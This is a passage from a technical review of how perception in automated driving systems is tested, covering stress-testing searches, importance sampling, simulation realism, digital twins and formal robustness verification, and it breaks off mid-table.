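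The main assumption, stated in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), is that the observations are independent samples from one distribution. Fleet records rarely meet it. If all 10,000 encounters come from Phoenix in summer, the 0.4 per cent applies to Phoenix in summer, not to Boston in January. Tagging mistakes also distort the result, because one wrongly tagged encounter can look like a type seen once.

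The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide encounters into types. If they class every encounter as "traffic", no new type can appear and the estimate is zero. If they class each of the 10,000 encounters as its own type, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, measured how the number of scenario categories affects whether a dataset counts as complete. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenarios from the highD recordings into categories. Then they simulated how many scenarios one would have to collect to be 95 per cent sure of having seen every category, including a hypothetical new one that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios. This took about 3,900 scenarios with 64 categories, 30,000 with 128 and 36,000 with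 253. They had about 14,000 scenarios, so their data would count as complete with 64 categories but incomplete with 128. They found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

If the hypothetical category occurs only once in 100,000 scenarios, about 300,000 scenarios are needed, however many categories there are. The new category then takes much longer to appear than any other, so the rule of three applies again.

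A type of situation seen once is hardly better supported than one never seen. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore estimate the probability of meeting a type that has fewer than a chosen number of examples. They tested this on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital admissions, not on driving. When they divided the data finely, about 95 per cent of the probability fell on types with fewer than five examples. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, so that result mainly reflects a small sample cut into many pieces. A driving team would also have to decide how finely to divide its data, since broad types can hide failures and very narrow ones almost all look untested. It can at least fix its types before collecting data, so that a fall in the estimate reflects new evidence rather than a change in definition.

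## How are tests found that make perception fail?

Testers who learn that their test set has no cyclists at night still don't know which such cyclists the detector would miss. To find out, they change images or simulated scenes until the detector fails. Some methods look for any failure, some for the most likely failures, and some estimate how often failures would happen in traffic.

### Comparing two outputs

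To test whether a detector copes with rain, a tester can use software to add rain to an image of a dry street, then run the detector on both versions. If the detector reports a pedestrian in the dry image but not in the wet one, at least one of the outputs is wrong, and the tester can tell this without labelling either image. This method is called metamorphic testing. The rule that links the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. Here, the rule is that adding rain must not make the detector miss a pedestrian it reported in the dry image.

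For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, the relation usually allows a small difference. If *S*(*x*) is the output for the original image and *S*(*x*′) the output for the altered one, the test passes when

|*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′)| ≤ *ε*

The tester has to choose *ε* and a relation that is true. A car should steer the same way round a bend in snow, for example, but it should not drive at the same speed. A detector that misses the pedestrian in both images passes the test. A detector can also fail because the software painted over the pedestrian while adding the rain.

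Older tools made simple changes to images, such as rotating them or adjusting their brightness. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to change camera images from a driving simulator more thoroughly. It altered the background, added snow or narrowed the lane. A steering network's output should have stayed nearly the same after each change, and they checked whether a violation of this rule predicted a crash. The snow test raised an alarm in 141 of 196 crash cases, or 72 per cent. The best of the earlier methods they compared, which raises an alarm when an image differs too much from the training images, did so in 55 per cent of crash cases.

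They also report that 66 per cent of their snow relation's alarms were correct, against 37 per cent for the earlier method. This comparison is misleading, because they tried the snow relation on 480 cases without a crash and the earlier method on 2,848. The snow relation catches more crashes, but it raised a false alarm in 15 per cent of the cases without a crash, against 6.4 per cent for the earlier method. On 2,848 such cases, it would raise about 427 false alarms, and only about 25 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

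### Searching for the smallest safety margin

Most random changes to a scene are harmless. A search saves runs by using the result of each one to choose the next.

A genetic algorithm can search for versions of a scenario in which the car hits someone. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, for example, a tester can vary when she appears, how fast she walks and how dark her coat is. The software simulates 20 random versions and records the smallest gap between her and the car in each. It keeps the five versions with the smallest gaps, makes small random changes to them, called mutations, and simulates the results. If the smallest gap falls from 6 metres to 3 and then to half a metre over successive rounds, the search is getting closer to a collision. A record of only "crash" or "no crash" would not show which versions came closer, so it could not guide the search until the first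 crash.

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to test the planner of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. The planner's code sorts driving into 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. They analysed the code and found 80 possible transitions between scenes, 30 of which they could test. They added one other vehicle to each transition, with 32 combinations of position and manoeuvre, and let the algorithm vary that vehicle's movements. A test failed if the car driven by Apollo hit something, got stuck, or didn't complete its trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

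A set of 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous runs, which were traced by hand to 15 causes. At least 407 of the 520 runs involved no collision. In one case, the planner's limit for a lane change was 3.8 metres but the centres of the two lanes were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never changed lanes and gave the driver no warning. Four of the causes were patched without apparent side effects.

In the most interesting case for perception, which occurred only twice, Apollo did not reliably detect a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. The car could still have stopped within about 6.5 metres, but the planner did not allow full braking because it was set to keep the ride comfortable, and the car hit the vehicle. A tester looking only at perception would have blamed the late detection, and a test of the planner with a perfect object list might have found nothing.

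In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four. Removing either the scene transitions or the genetic algorithm reduced SafePlanner's total to about seven, so both seem to help, although the comparison is small. The score that guides the search could probably be improved, because it uses the average distance to the other vehicle over the whole run. A car that stays 20 metres away for 19 seconds and comes within 1 metre for one second still averages 19 metres.

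A learned planner has no code that lists its scenes. Testers could vary the traffic around it in the same way and use the same three definitions of failure, but they could not extract the transitions or trace a failure to a wrong condition.

### The likeliest path to a failure

A search guided only by the gap tends to find bizarre events, such as a pedestrian who sprints out, stops and runs back. Anthony Corso, then a researcher at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, says in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". He compares this testing to a video game played in reverse, where the player wins by making the car crash.

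Adaptive stress testing scores likely crashes higher than unlikely ones. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a pedestrian's measured position, and adds the logarithm of that disturbance's probability to its score. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the highest score goes to the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. The algorithm often learns which disturbances to choose through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score.

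Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the car crashes after either one 3-metre error or six half-metre errors in the same direction. An error of *z* standard deviations has a log-likelihood of −*z*²/2, leaving out a constant. The single large error is six standard deviations, so its log-likelihood is −18. The six small errors have −0.5 each, or −3 in total. The difference of 15 makes the run of small errors about 3 million (e¹⁵) times more likely, though an engineer inventing tests by hand might well have started with the 3-metre error.

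The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the probabilities. Low sun, for example, can easily cause a long run of misses. If the model treats successive misses as independent, it assigns such a run a probability near zero, and the algorithm will select almost any other route to a crash.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial driving system for trucks. It also covers diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce disturbances that lead to failures. Both methods found failures where ordinary random runs found none. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, then extracted a pattern of sensor noise common to the failures. Engineers can replay such a pattern in other scenarios, which makes it more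 useful than a long list of separate crashes.

### Aiming at chosen conditions

If a coverage table has an empty cell, testers want failures specifically from that cell. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, developed a generator called DeepAtash for this purpose. The tester specifies a range for each chosen feature of the input. The search then favours inputs that are close to those ranges, bring the network closer to failing and differ from inputs already found.

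This takes a lot of computation in driving tests because every candidate needs a full simulation. A second version, DeepAtash-LR, avoids many of these simulations by training a surrogate, a model that predicts a simulation's outcome with little computation. Zohdinasab found the surrogate indispensable for producing driving failures with the chosen features. Further training on these failures improved the driving system on feature combinations that its developers had overlooked.

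Testers can also describe a whole family of scenes in Scenic, a programming language designed for this by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A Scenic program might place a van within half a metre of the kerb, at an angle of up to 10 degrees, with a pedestrian 1 to 3 metres beyond it, and require that the car's camera can see at least part of the pedestrian. The software draws random values within these limits and discards any scene that breaks the requirement. One short program can produce thousands of scenes, and a colleague can read it and spot missing cases, such as a double-parked van.

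The draws follow the ranges in the program, though, rather than how van drivers actually behave. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 2 per cent of the scenes may therefore miss a different percentage of such pedestrians on the road.

### From failures to a failure rate

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mainly in dangerous situations and still estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic. Let *x* stand for everything that varies in a test run, *p*(*x*) for its probability in ordinary traffic, and *F*(*x*) for the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

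*P* = sum over all *x* of *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

The direct way to estimate the failure probability *P* is to simulate *n* ordinary runs and count the failures. The expected count is *nP*, and it varies by chance by about √(*nP*), so the relative error is about 1/√(*nP*). An error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events in general, similarly gives about 10 million runs for a rate of one in 100,000.

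Now let the tester draw runs from a different distribution *q*(*x*), in which dangerous situations are common. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = sum over all *x* of *F*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*)

This is the average of *F*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over runs drawn from *q*. The tester therefore gives each failure a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights, and divides the total by the number of runs. If the tests make a situation 10,000 times more common, a failure in that situation counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

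For example, assume that a car crashes only when another vehicle cuts in close ahead, and then only once in 50 times.

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a close cut-in | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Runs with a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Runs needed for a 10 per cent error | 100 million | 10,000 |

In 10,000 altered runs we expect 100 crashes, whose weights add up to 0.01. Dividing by 10,000 gives one in a million, the correct rate.

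The saving depends on the weights being nearly equal. If 99 of the crashes have a weight of 1/10,000 and the last has a weight of 1/100, that one crash doubles the estimate. To measure the loss, statisticians divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here the result is about 4, so the 100 crashes are about as informative as four equally weighted ones.

A more serious error occurs if *q*(*x*) is zero for any failure that can occur under *p*. Suppose the car also hits a pedestrian once in a million runs because of glare, and the altered tests never include glare. The true rate is then two in a million, but the estimate stays at one in a million with a stated error of 10 per cent, and the omission cannot be detected from the results.

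Subset simulation estimates the same rate without requiring the tester to choose *q* in advance. It divides a rare failure into stages. For example, one run in ten might come within 5 metres of a collision, one in ten of those within 3 metres, and so on. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the failure rate is one in a million. At each stage, the software makes new runs by slightly changing those that reached it. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate takes about 6,000 runs, although its error is larger than if the runs were independent. In the review *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners report that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables remain a key limitation.

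### The claim of a thousandfold speed-up

Importance sampling is difficult in traffic because a run consists of many decisions, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a tester changes the probabilities slightly at each of 100 steps, so that each ratio lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the weight can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by altering the traffic at only a few moments.

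Two years later, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments. At each one, the network sets the probability that a nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. Otherwise, the vehicle behaves as it would in ordinary traffic. Almost all driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the network learned nothing useful when they were left in.

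On a simulated two-lane road, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million runs of 400 metres with ordinary testing and 91,000 with the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 altered runs. At that rate, about 9,400 runs would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight in the estimate. The actual number was about ten times as high, presumably because the weights varied.

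They checked the weighted results against 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed within the precision of the estimates. At the measured crash rate, those ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but too few to learn much about each type of crash.

The higher figure of 100,000 comes from test tracks, where a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among simulated vehicles. The estimate settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. The ordinary figure must be a calculation, because nobody could have driven 20 million laps, and no direct measurement exists to confirm the track estimates. The tests varied only the traffic and the road layout, so they provide little evidence about perception in rain or low sun.

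Later work has concentrated on the method's weak point, which is how accurately *p* is known. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator built on the same idea, acknowledges that the estimate is accurate only if the simulated traffic represents real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in simulated traffic at one roundabout, close to the 1.21 in the real record. However, this result covers only a single place with years of police reports to compare against.

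*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the simulated crashes resemble real crash statistics. It assumes that the number of crashes a mistake causes rises in proportion to how often the mistake is made. Because this holds only for small changes, it repeats the adjustment in small steps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a crash rate for Autoware about 1,000 times that of an average human driver, or roughly three crashes per 1,000 miles. A 50 per cent error in the traffic model would not change the verdict on a system with such a high crash rate, but it could easily do so for a system close to the human rate.

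### Failures that are not faults

A raw count of failures is a poor measure of either the vehicle or the search. A search that has found one crash will usually find dozens of similar ones, because slightly changed versions of a failing scenario tend to fail too. In the SafePlanner trial, each of the 15 causes accounted for about 35 hazardous runs on average. Testers should therefore report distinct causes, though identifying them there took a lot of manual work, even with readable code.

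Other failures come from test scenes that could not occur in reality. A simulated pedestrian may accelerate faster than any person can, and the coverage tools DeepXplore and DeepTest turned some street scenes completely white. Testers can restrict the search to physically possible movements and inspect a sample of the results. Even a possible scene may be so rare that fixing the failure isn't worth the effort, so adaptive stress testing scores how probable each scenario is. A failure found in simulation also may not occur on a real road.

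Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) that many published tests fail vehicles unfairly. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If a search makes a pedestrian step out 10 metres ahead, the car will hit her even with perfect perception, unless it can steer around her. Testers can check for this by rerunning each crash with the true object list in place of the perception output. If the car still crashes, the fault does not lie in perception alone.

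This criticism can be overstated. At 30 km/h the same car would stop in about 7 metres, and a careful driver might have slowed down beside a row of parked cars. Li and colleagues only analyse conditions in which other road users obey the rules, but real vehicles also have to handle people who don't.

They also warn about tests that are too easy to pass. If a car drives through a green traffic light without changing speed, the tester cannot know whether it noticed the light. A useful test forces the car to do something it would not otherwise have done.

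Their most important objection is that testers infer too much from a pass. Many methods assume that a vehicle which handles a hard case will handle easier ones, a property they call rationality. Methods that measure coverage also assume determinacy, meaning that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from one position would also complete it if it started from any point along the way. Most of the eight open-source driving systems they tested lacked these properties. They conclude that testing cannot at present give strong guarantees and that developers should design systems to have both properties. It is unclear how to build them into a learned planner.

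### After the search

Corso hopes that the longer a search runs without finding a failure, the more confidence it justifies. That is reasonable if the search is known to be good at finding failures, but the number of runs alone doesn't show that it is. The rule of three applies only to runs drawn at random from traffic. A directed search doesn't draw its runs this way, and all of them may have tested similar, harmless conditions. Testers can check the search by planting a known fault, such as a detector that misses cyclists in fog, and seeing whether the search finds it.

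If engineers train the network on the failures a search finds, those failures can no longer serve as an independent test, because the network may have learned those particular scenes. Keeping some failures out of training helps only if their causes differ from those of the rest. If a team had 520 failures with 15 causes and set aside half of them at random, nearly every cause would appear in both halves. The retrained network could then pass the held-out half without having improved on any cause it wasn't trained on. The team would do better to set aside every failure that has certain causes, and to run a new search on the retrained network, which may have different weaknesses.

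## Can results from simulation and digital twins be trusted?

Most failures that a search finds happen in a simulator, so testers need to know whether they would also happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of misleading simulation result. A false alarm is a failure in simulation that doesn't occur in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when a vehicle passes in simulation but would fail in reality, which can lead to deaths.

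### Does the perception network run at all?

Simulated miles provide evidence about perception only if the perception network runs during the simulation. In some kinds of simulation it doesn't.

| Kind of simulation | What the driving system receives | Does the perception network run? | Can the car change what it meets next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Real camera, lidar and radar data | Yes | No |
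| Object-list simulation | A list of road users and their positions | No | Yes |
| Rendered sensor simulation | Sensor data computed from a hand-built 3D scene | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstructed scene | Sensor data computed from a 3D scene fitted to a real recording | Yes | Yes, near the recorded path |
| Learned world model | Sensor data produced by a generative network | Yes | Yes, if the model takes the car's actions as input |

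Replay gives the network real images, but the recording stays the same even if new software brakes earlier.

Simulating object lists is a good way to test a planner. Testers can delete objects from the list to imitate misses, but then they are testing the planner against their own idea of how perception fails.

*CARLA* and similar simulators draw the scene much as a video game does. According to *SimScale* (2025), such graphics differ significantly from reality, and researchers have tried to reduce the gap by reconstructing real scenes or generating new ones. One reconstruction method, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. Testers can then move the camera or add a vehicle. A world model is a network that has learned from a large amount of video to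 produce plausible sensor data, without such a 3D scene.

### What makes a simulator a digital twin

*Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins* (Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2024) lists three features of a digital twin: it represents a product as built, the product operates in the real world, and the twin receives data from it. Unlike a design model, which shows a vehicle as it could be, a twin shows the vehicle in its actual state.

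One example is iseAuto, a self-driving shuttle on the campus of Tallinn University of Technology. Its digital twin has the same sensor configuration and drives in a virtual copy of the test area. The simulator provides the position of every object, so nobody has to label the images. Software compares the true objects with the detected ones frame by frame and reports the success rate for each range of distances, such as 0–10 and 10–20 metres. Engineers can also give the shuttle and its twin the same input, and a difference in their responses may indicate a fault.

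Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, use the term "digital twin" more loosely. Their framework combines detailed maps, programmable traffic, sensor models, vehicle dynamics and a tool for injecting faults, but does not include a flow of data from a particular vehicle in service. In one experiment, they discarded some of the camera's images. The simulated car completed 97 per cent of its overtaking manoeuvres with 1 per cent of the images missing, but 55 per cent with 10 per cent missing. At the higher loss rate, it still completed 94 per cent of the runs in which it followed another vehicle.

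That is useful for deciding which manoeuvre to examine first, but the percentages are less certain. Yu and colleagues compared the simulation with real recordings from nuScenes only on the time the software took to compute its response. They found a close match, but a detector can take equally long over two images and find the pedestrian in only one. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that calling a system a digital twin doesn't establish that it corresponds to reality.

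### From the simulator to the test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated cases with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car, hesitates and walks on. A program written in the language Scenic varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They then repeated seven of these versions on a track, in 23 runs, with a robotic dummy as the pedestrian.

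| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe or marginal | 15 | 1 | 14 |

On the track, 62.5 per cent of the runs that repeated cases the simulator had rated unsafe were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of the other runs were safe. A run counted as safe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian stayed more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper of a large car is about 2.5 metres from the car's centre, so a run could count as safe with hardly any gap between the car and the pedestrian. The only collision occurred in a case the simulator had rated unsafe.

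Both percentages come from few runs. Even if the runs were independent, the 62.5 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 91 per cent, and the 93.3 per cent with one from 68 to almost 100. The runs repeated seven cases, so they provide less information than independent runs would.

The single unsafe run in the second row also matters more than it seems, because most simulated cases are safe. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) reports several dozen violations in simulation. If there were 50, and the track percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, about 31 of the 50 would be unsafe in reality, as would about 83 of the 1,244 that passed. The 83 is probably too high, since the 15 track runs in that row included marginal cases. Still, the simulator could have missed most of the real failures even if most of the violations it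 found were real.

The 2021 paper also reports significant differences between the car's simulated and real paths, although the simulated and real tests generally agreed on which cases were dangerous. Distances alone are not enough to tell whether perception, braking or the dummy's movement caused these differences.

### Comparing errors on paired scenes

Testers can isolate perception by running the same network on a real recording and on a simulated copy of it, then comparing the errors object by object. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the recordings and 10 of 100 in the copies. If it misses the same ten in both, the simulator is a good test of this detector. If it misses ten other pedestrians in the copies, the simulation reproduces none of the real misses and adds ten that did not occur in the recordings, even though the miss rates are the same.

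*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) comes close to this comparison. It rebuilds recorded driving clips in a simulator, then uses an image generator to make the rendered pictures look more like camera images. Three detectors trained on real images processed all three versions of the same clips, with these average precision scores (mAP, in per cent):

| Version of the clips | FCOS3D | DETR3D | PETR |
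|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 52.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Reconstruction | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Reconstruction after the image generator | 32.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

The reconstruction lowered the detectors' scores by 42 to 53 per cent, and the generator recovered at most about a quarter of that loss. Many of the failures in such a simulator would therefore be false alarms. More worryingly, the detectors' ranking changed. PETR was clearly the best on real images but DETR3D was ahead on the generated ones, so a developer who used the generated images to choose a detector would have picked the wrong one. The scores are also averages, which don't show whether a detector missed the same objects in each version.

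A simulator that produces more realistic images may not place vehicles more accurately. Realism is commonly measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values meaning a closer resemblance. When a simulated car swerves, the simulator has to render views from outside the recorded path. *SymDrive* (2025) compares methods for rendering a reconstructed scene from 3 metres to the side of that path. One method, Difix3D+, had a worse FID than a version of another, ReconDreamer++ (84 against 75), but a slightly better score for whether vehicles appeared where they should (0.578 against 0.566). The difference in the second score is small, but it shows that the two measures can disagree. Testers can't compare each rendered view with a real image of the same view, because none exists from the shifted position.

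Two other trials let the car drive itself. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) replayed 50 clips of a car following another vehicle or meeting one that cut in. It compared runs that reused the real perception results with runs in which the perception software processed rendered images. The simulated car's accumulated deviation from the real path was similar in both, and the paper concludes that developers no longer need to bypass perception. That conclusion seems too broad to draw from average path errors in two kinds of traffic, because a detector could miss a roadside pedestrian without changing the car's path in any of these clips.

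*Cam2Sim* (2026) turned a recording into a simulated scene in which an end-to-end model could drive. The model's behaviour was closer to the real runs when the scene was rendered with Gaussian splatting than with standard graphics, but the test covered only one urban scenario.

Some evidence for generated images concerns training rather than testing. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a detector trained on generated videos scored 40.6 per cent on real images, compared with 35.1 per cent for one trained on the original CARLA graphics. The generated videos were better training data, but the experiment doesn't show that a detector would fail on the same scenes in generated and real images.

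Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, checking each for measurements of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 reported more than one of these, and three reported all four. The reviewers call for collections of paired runs that report every combination of pass and fail, as the track table above does.

### Correcting for a known gap

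A simulator with a known error can still reduce the amount of real testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention a method called Sim2Val, which uses a statistical technique known as control variates. Testers run a sample of scenes both in reality and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation only. Their estimate of the real failure rate is

real rate in the sample − *β* × (simulated rate in the sample − simulated rate in all runs)

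The factor *β* depends on how closely real and simulated results vary together. Suppose 12 per cent of the sampled scenes fail on the track and 10 per cent of the same scenes fail in simulation, while 8 per cent of all simulated runs fail. The sample was evidently harder than average, so with *β* = 1 the corrected estimate is 12 − (10 − 8) = 10 per cent.

The benefit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the paired results. With the best *β* and plenty of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 real tests give an estimate as precise as about 526 would without the simulator. At 0.3, they match only about 110, so the simulator hardly helps. Running more simulations can't make up for a low correlation. The sample must also represent the conditions in question, because a correlation measured on dry days may not hold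 in rain.

### When a learned generator tests a learned detector

Waymo (2026) announced a world model for testing that generates both camera and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. One simulation begins with a real event and switches to generated data as the car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also describes simulated encounters with elephants and tornadoes.

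These examples, all from the company's own demonstrations, show the range of scenes the model can produce. But a realistic simulated elephant isn't evidence that the detector would respond the same way to a real one. To show that, Waymo would have to generate copies of real events and compare its perception errors on the copies with those on the originals.

Testing can also become circular if a company trains its generator and its detector on the same fleet recordings, because rare events missing from the recordings may also be missing from the tests. A generator trained without examples of a person crawling across a road is unlikely to produce one, so the detector will probably not be tested on that case. The generator may also produce mostly typical pedestrians, with clear outlines and ordinary clothes, which are easiest to detect. The detector would then pass thousands of tests that add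 little to what its training data already covered.

Waymo answers that Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos before Waymo adapted it to driving. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model can therefore be used to explore situations the fleet never observed. This weakens the objection for camera images, since elephants are common in video. It is less convincing for lidar, because ordinary video contains no lidar measurements and the model has to infer an elephant's lidar returns from those of other objects.

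Developers can test for circularity by withholding some real rare events from the training data of both the generator and the detector. They then generate similar events and check whether the detector makes the same errors on the generated and real versions. Agreement with a second simulator is weaker evidence because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues caution, it doesn't imply agreement with physical tests. Two generators trained on similar videos may also have the same gaps.

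As with scenes drawn from a Scenic program, the failure rate in generated scenes isn't the failure rate on the road.

### Keeping a twin up to date

A twin that matched its vehicle in January may no longer match it in June, because brakes wear and mechanics replace parts. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, propose checking the match continually with data from normal operation. One of their measures divides the difference between the prediction *P* and the measurement *D* by the standard deviation *σ* of repeated simulations:

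|*P* − *D*| / *σ*

Suppose the twin predicts that the car stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, but the real car needs 13.2 metres. The difference is three standard deviations, more than chance would normally produce. If it persists, engineers can use the recorded stops to correct the twin's deceleration from 8 to about 7.3 metres per second squared.

Mertens and Denil demonstrated the method on a gantry crane. Applying it to a car's perception is harder, since no single number describes a scratched lens or a repainted crossing. A team could rebuild a sample of recent drives in simulation each month and check whether the detector's misses there still match its misses on the road. It would also have to repeat the comparison after retraining the network, even if the car and the road stayed the same. The three detectors above lost different shares of their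 scores on identical images, so a gap measured for one network doesn't apply to another.

Data from normal operation also cover only the conditions the vehicle has encountered. If a car has never braked on ice, engineers can't use its data to check whether its digital twin simulates braking on ice correctly.

### What regulators ask for

*Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports that United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving, known as NATM, require manufacturers to show that their virtual toolchain is credible. The toolchain is the models and software that produce the simulated results. The paper adds that no universally accepted standard exists for developing or evaluating one. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise say that researchers still have to turn the guidelines' aims into measurable limits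 on discrepancies.

Under a definition that Mertens and Denil quote, a model is valid only for stated conditions, to a stated accuracy and for a stated purpose, which suggests that such a limit should specify all three. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that on dry roads by day, fewer than 1 per cent of the cases that pass in simulation would fail in reality. By the rule of three, supporting this claim with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 independent real runs of such cases without a failure, whereas Fremont and colleagues had 15 runs, with one failure.

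That evidence is difficult to gather. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad ran a workshop and a survey at the end of a three-year project that compared track tests of a Volvo XC90 with simulations. Participants complained that track time was scarce and that a few runs per scenario couldn't support statistical conclusions. They also lacked accurate sensor models, because suppliers don't want to reveal the limitations of their products. A manufacturer may therefore have to vouch for a simulated sensor without being able to inspect how it works.

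## What can be proved about a perception network?

A test checks one image at a time, so even a well-aimed search leaves almost all possible images untested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Researchers can now do this for some perception networks, mostly small ones, and mostly for sets of images that a person could hardly tell apart.

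### Local robustness and adversarial examples

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that a network's output stays acceptable for every input within a stated small distance of a given input. For a classifier *N*, an image *x*⁰ and a distance *ε*, it requires

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*⁰) for every image *x* in which no pixel value differs from *x*⁰ by more than *ε*

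Most image files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so *ε* = 1/255 lets every value move up or down by one level. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with three options each, so even with this tiny change the number of possible images has 1,466 digits.

An adversarial example is an image in this set that the network gets wrong, like the school bus that AlexNet classified as an ostrich. Such images can exist because a network adds up the effects of many inputs. Suppose moving any one of the 3,072 values by one step changes the "pedestrian" score by 0.001, up or down. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06. An attacker can compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel value, and use it to pick the harmful direction for every value, which shifts the score by 3.07. Testing with random noise will therefore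 rarely find an adversarial example, even when many exist.

A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) presented an early method that always finds a misclassification in the chosen region if there is one. The user must choose a region in which every image should have the same label. This is safe to assume for one step of brightness, but with a large *ε* the region could include images in which a distant pedestrian has faded into the hedge behind her.

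### A bound worked by hand

Verifiers can't try every image, so they calculate limits on the output instead. A toy network with two inputs shows how:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) + 0.2

ReLU, the most common function in such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network reports a pedestrian when *y* is above 0. The given image has *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.2, and *ε* is 0.1, so *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval bound propagation calculates the smallest and largest possible values at each step.

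| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
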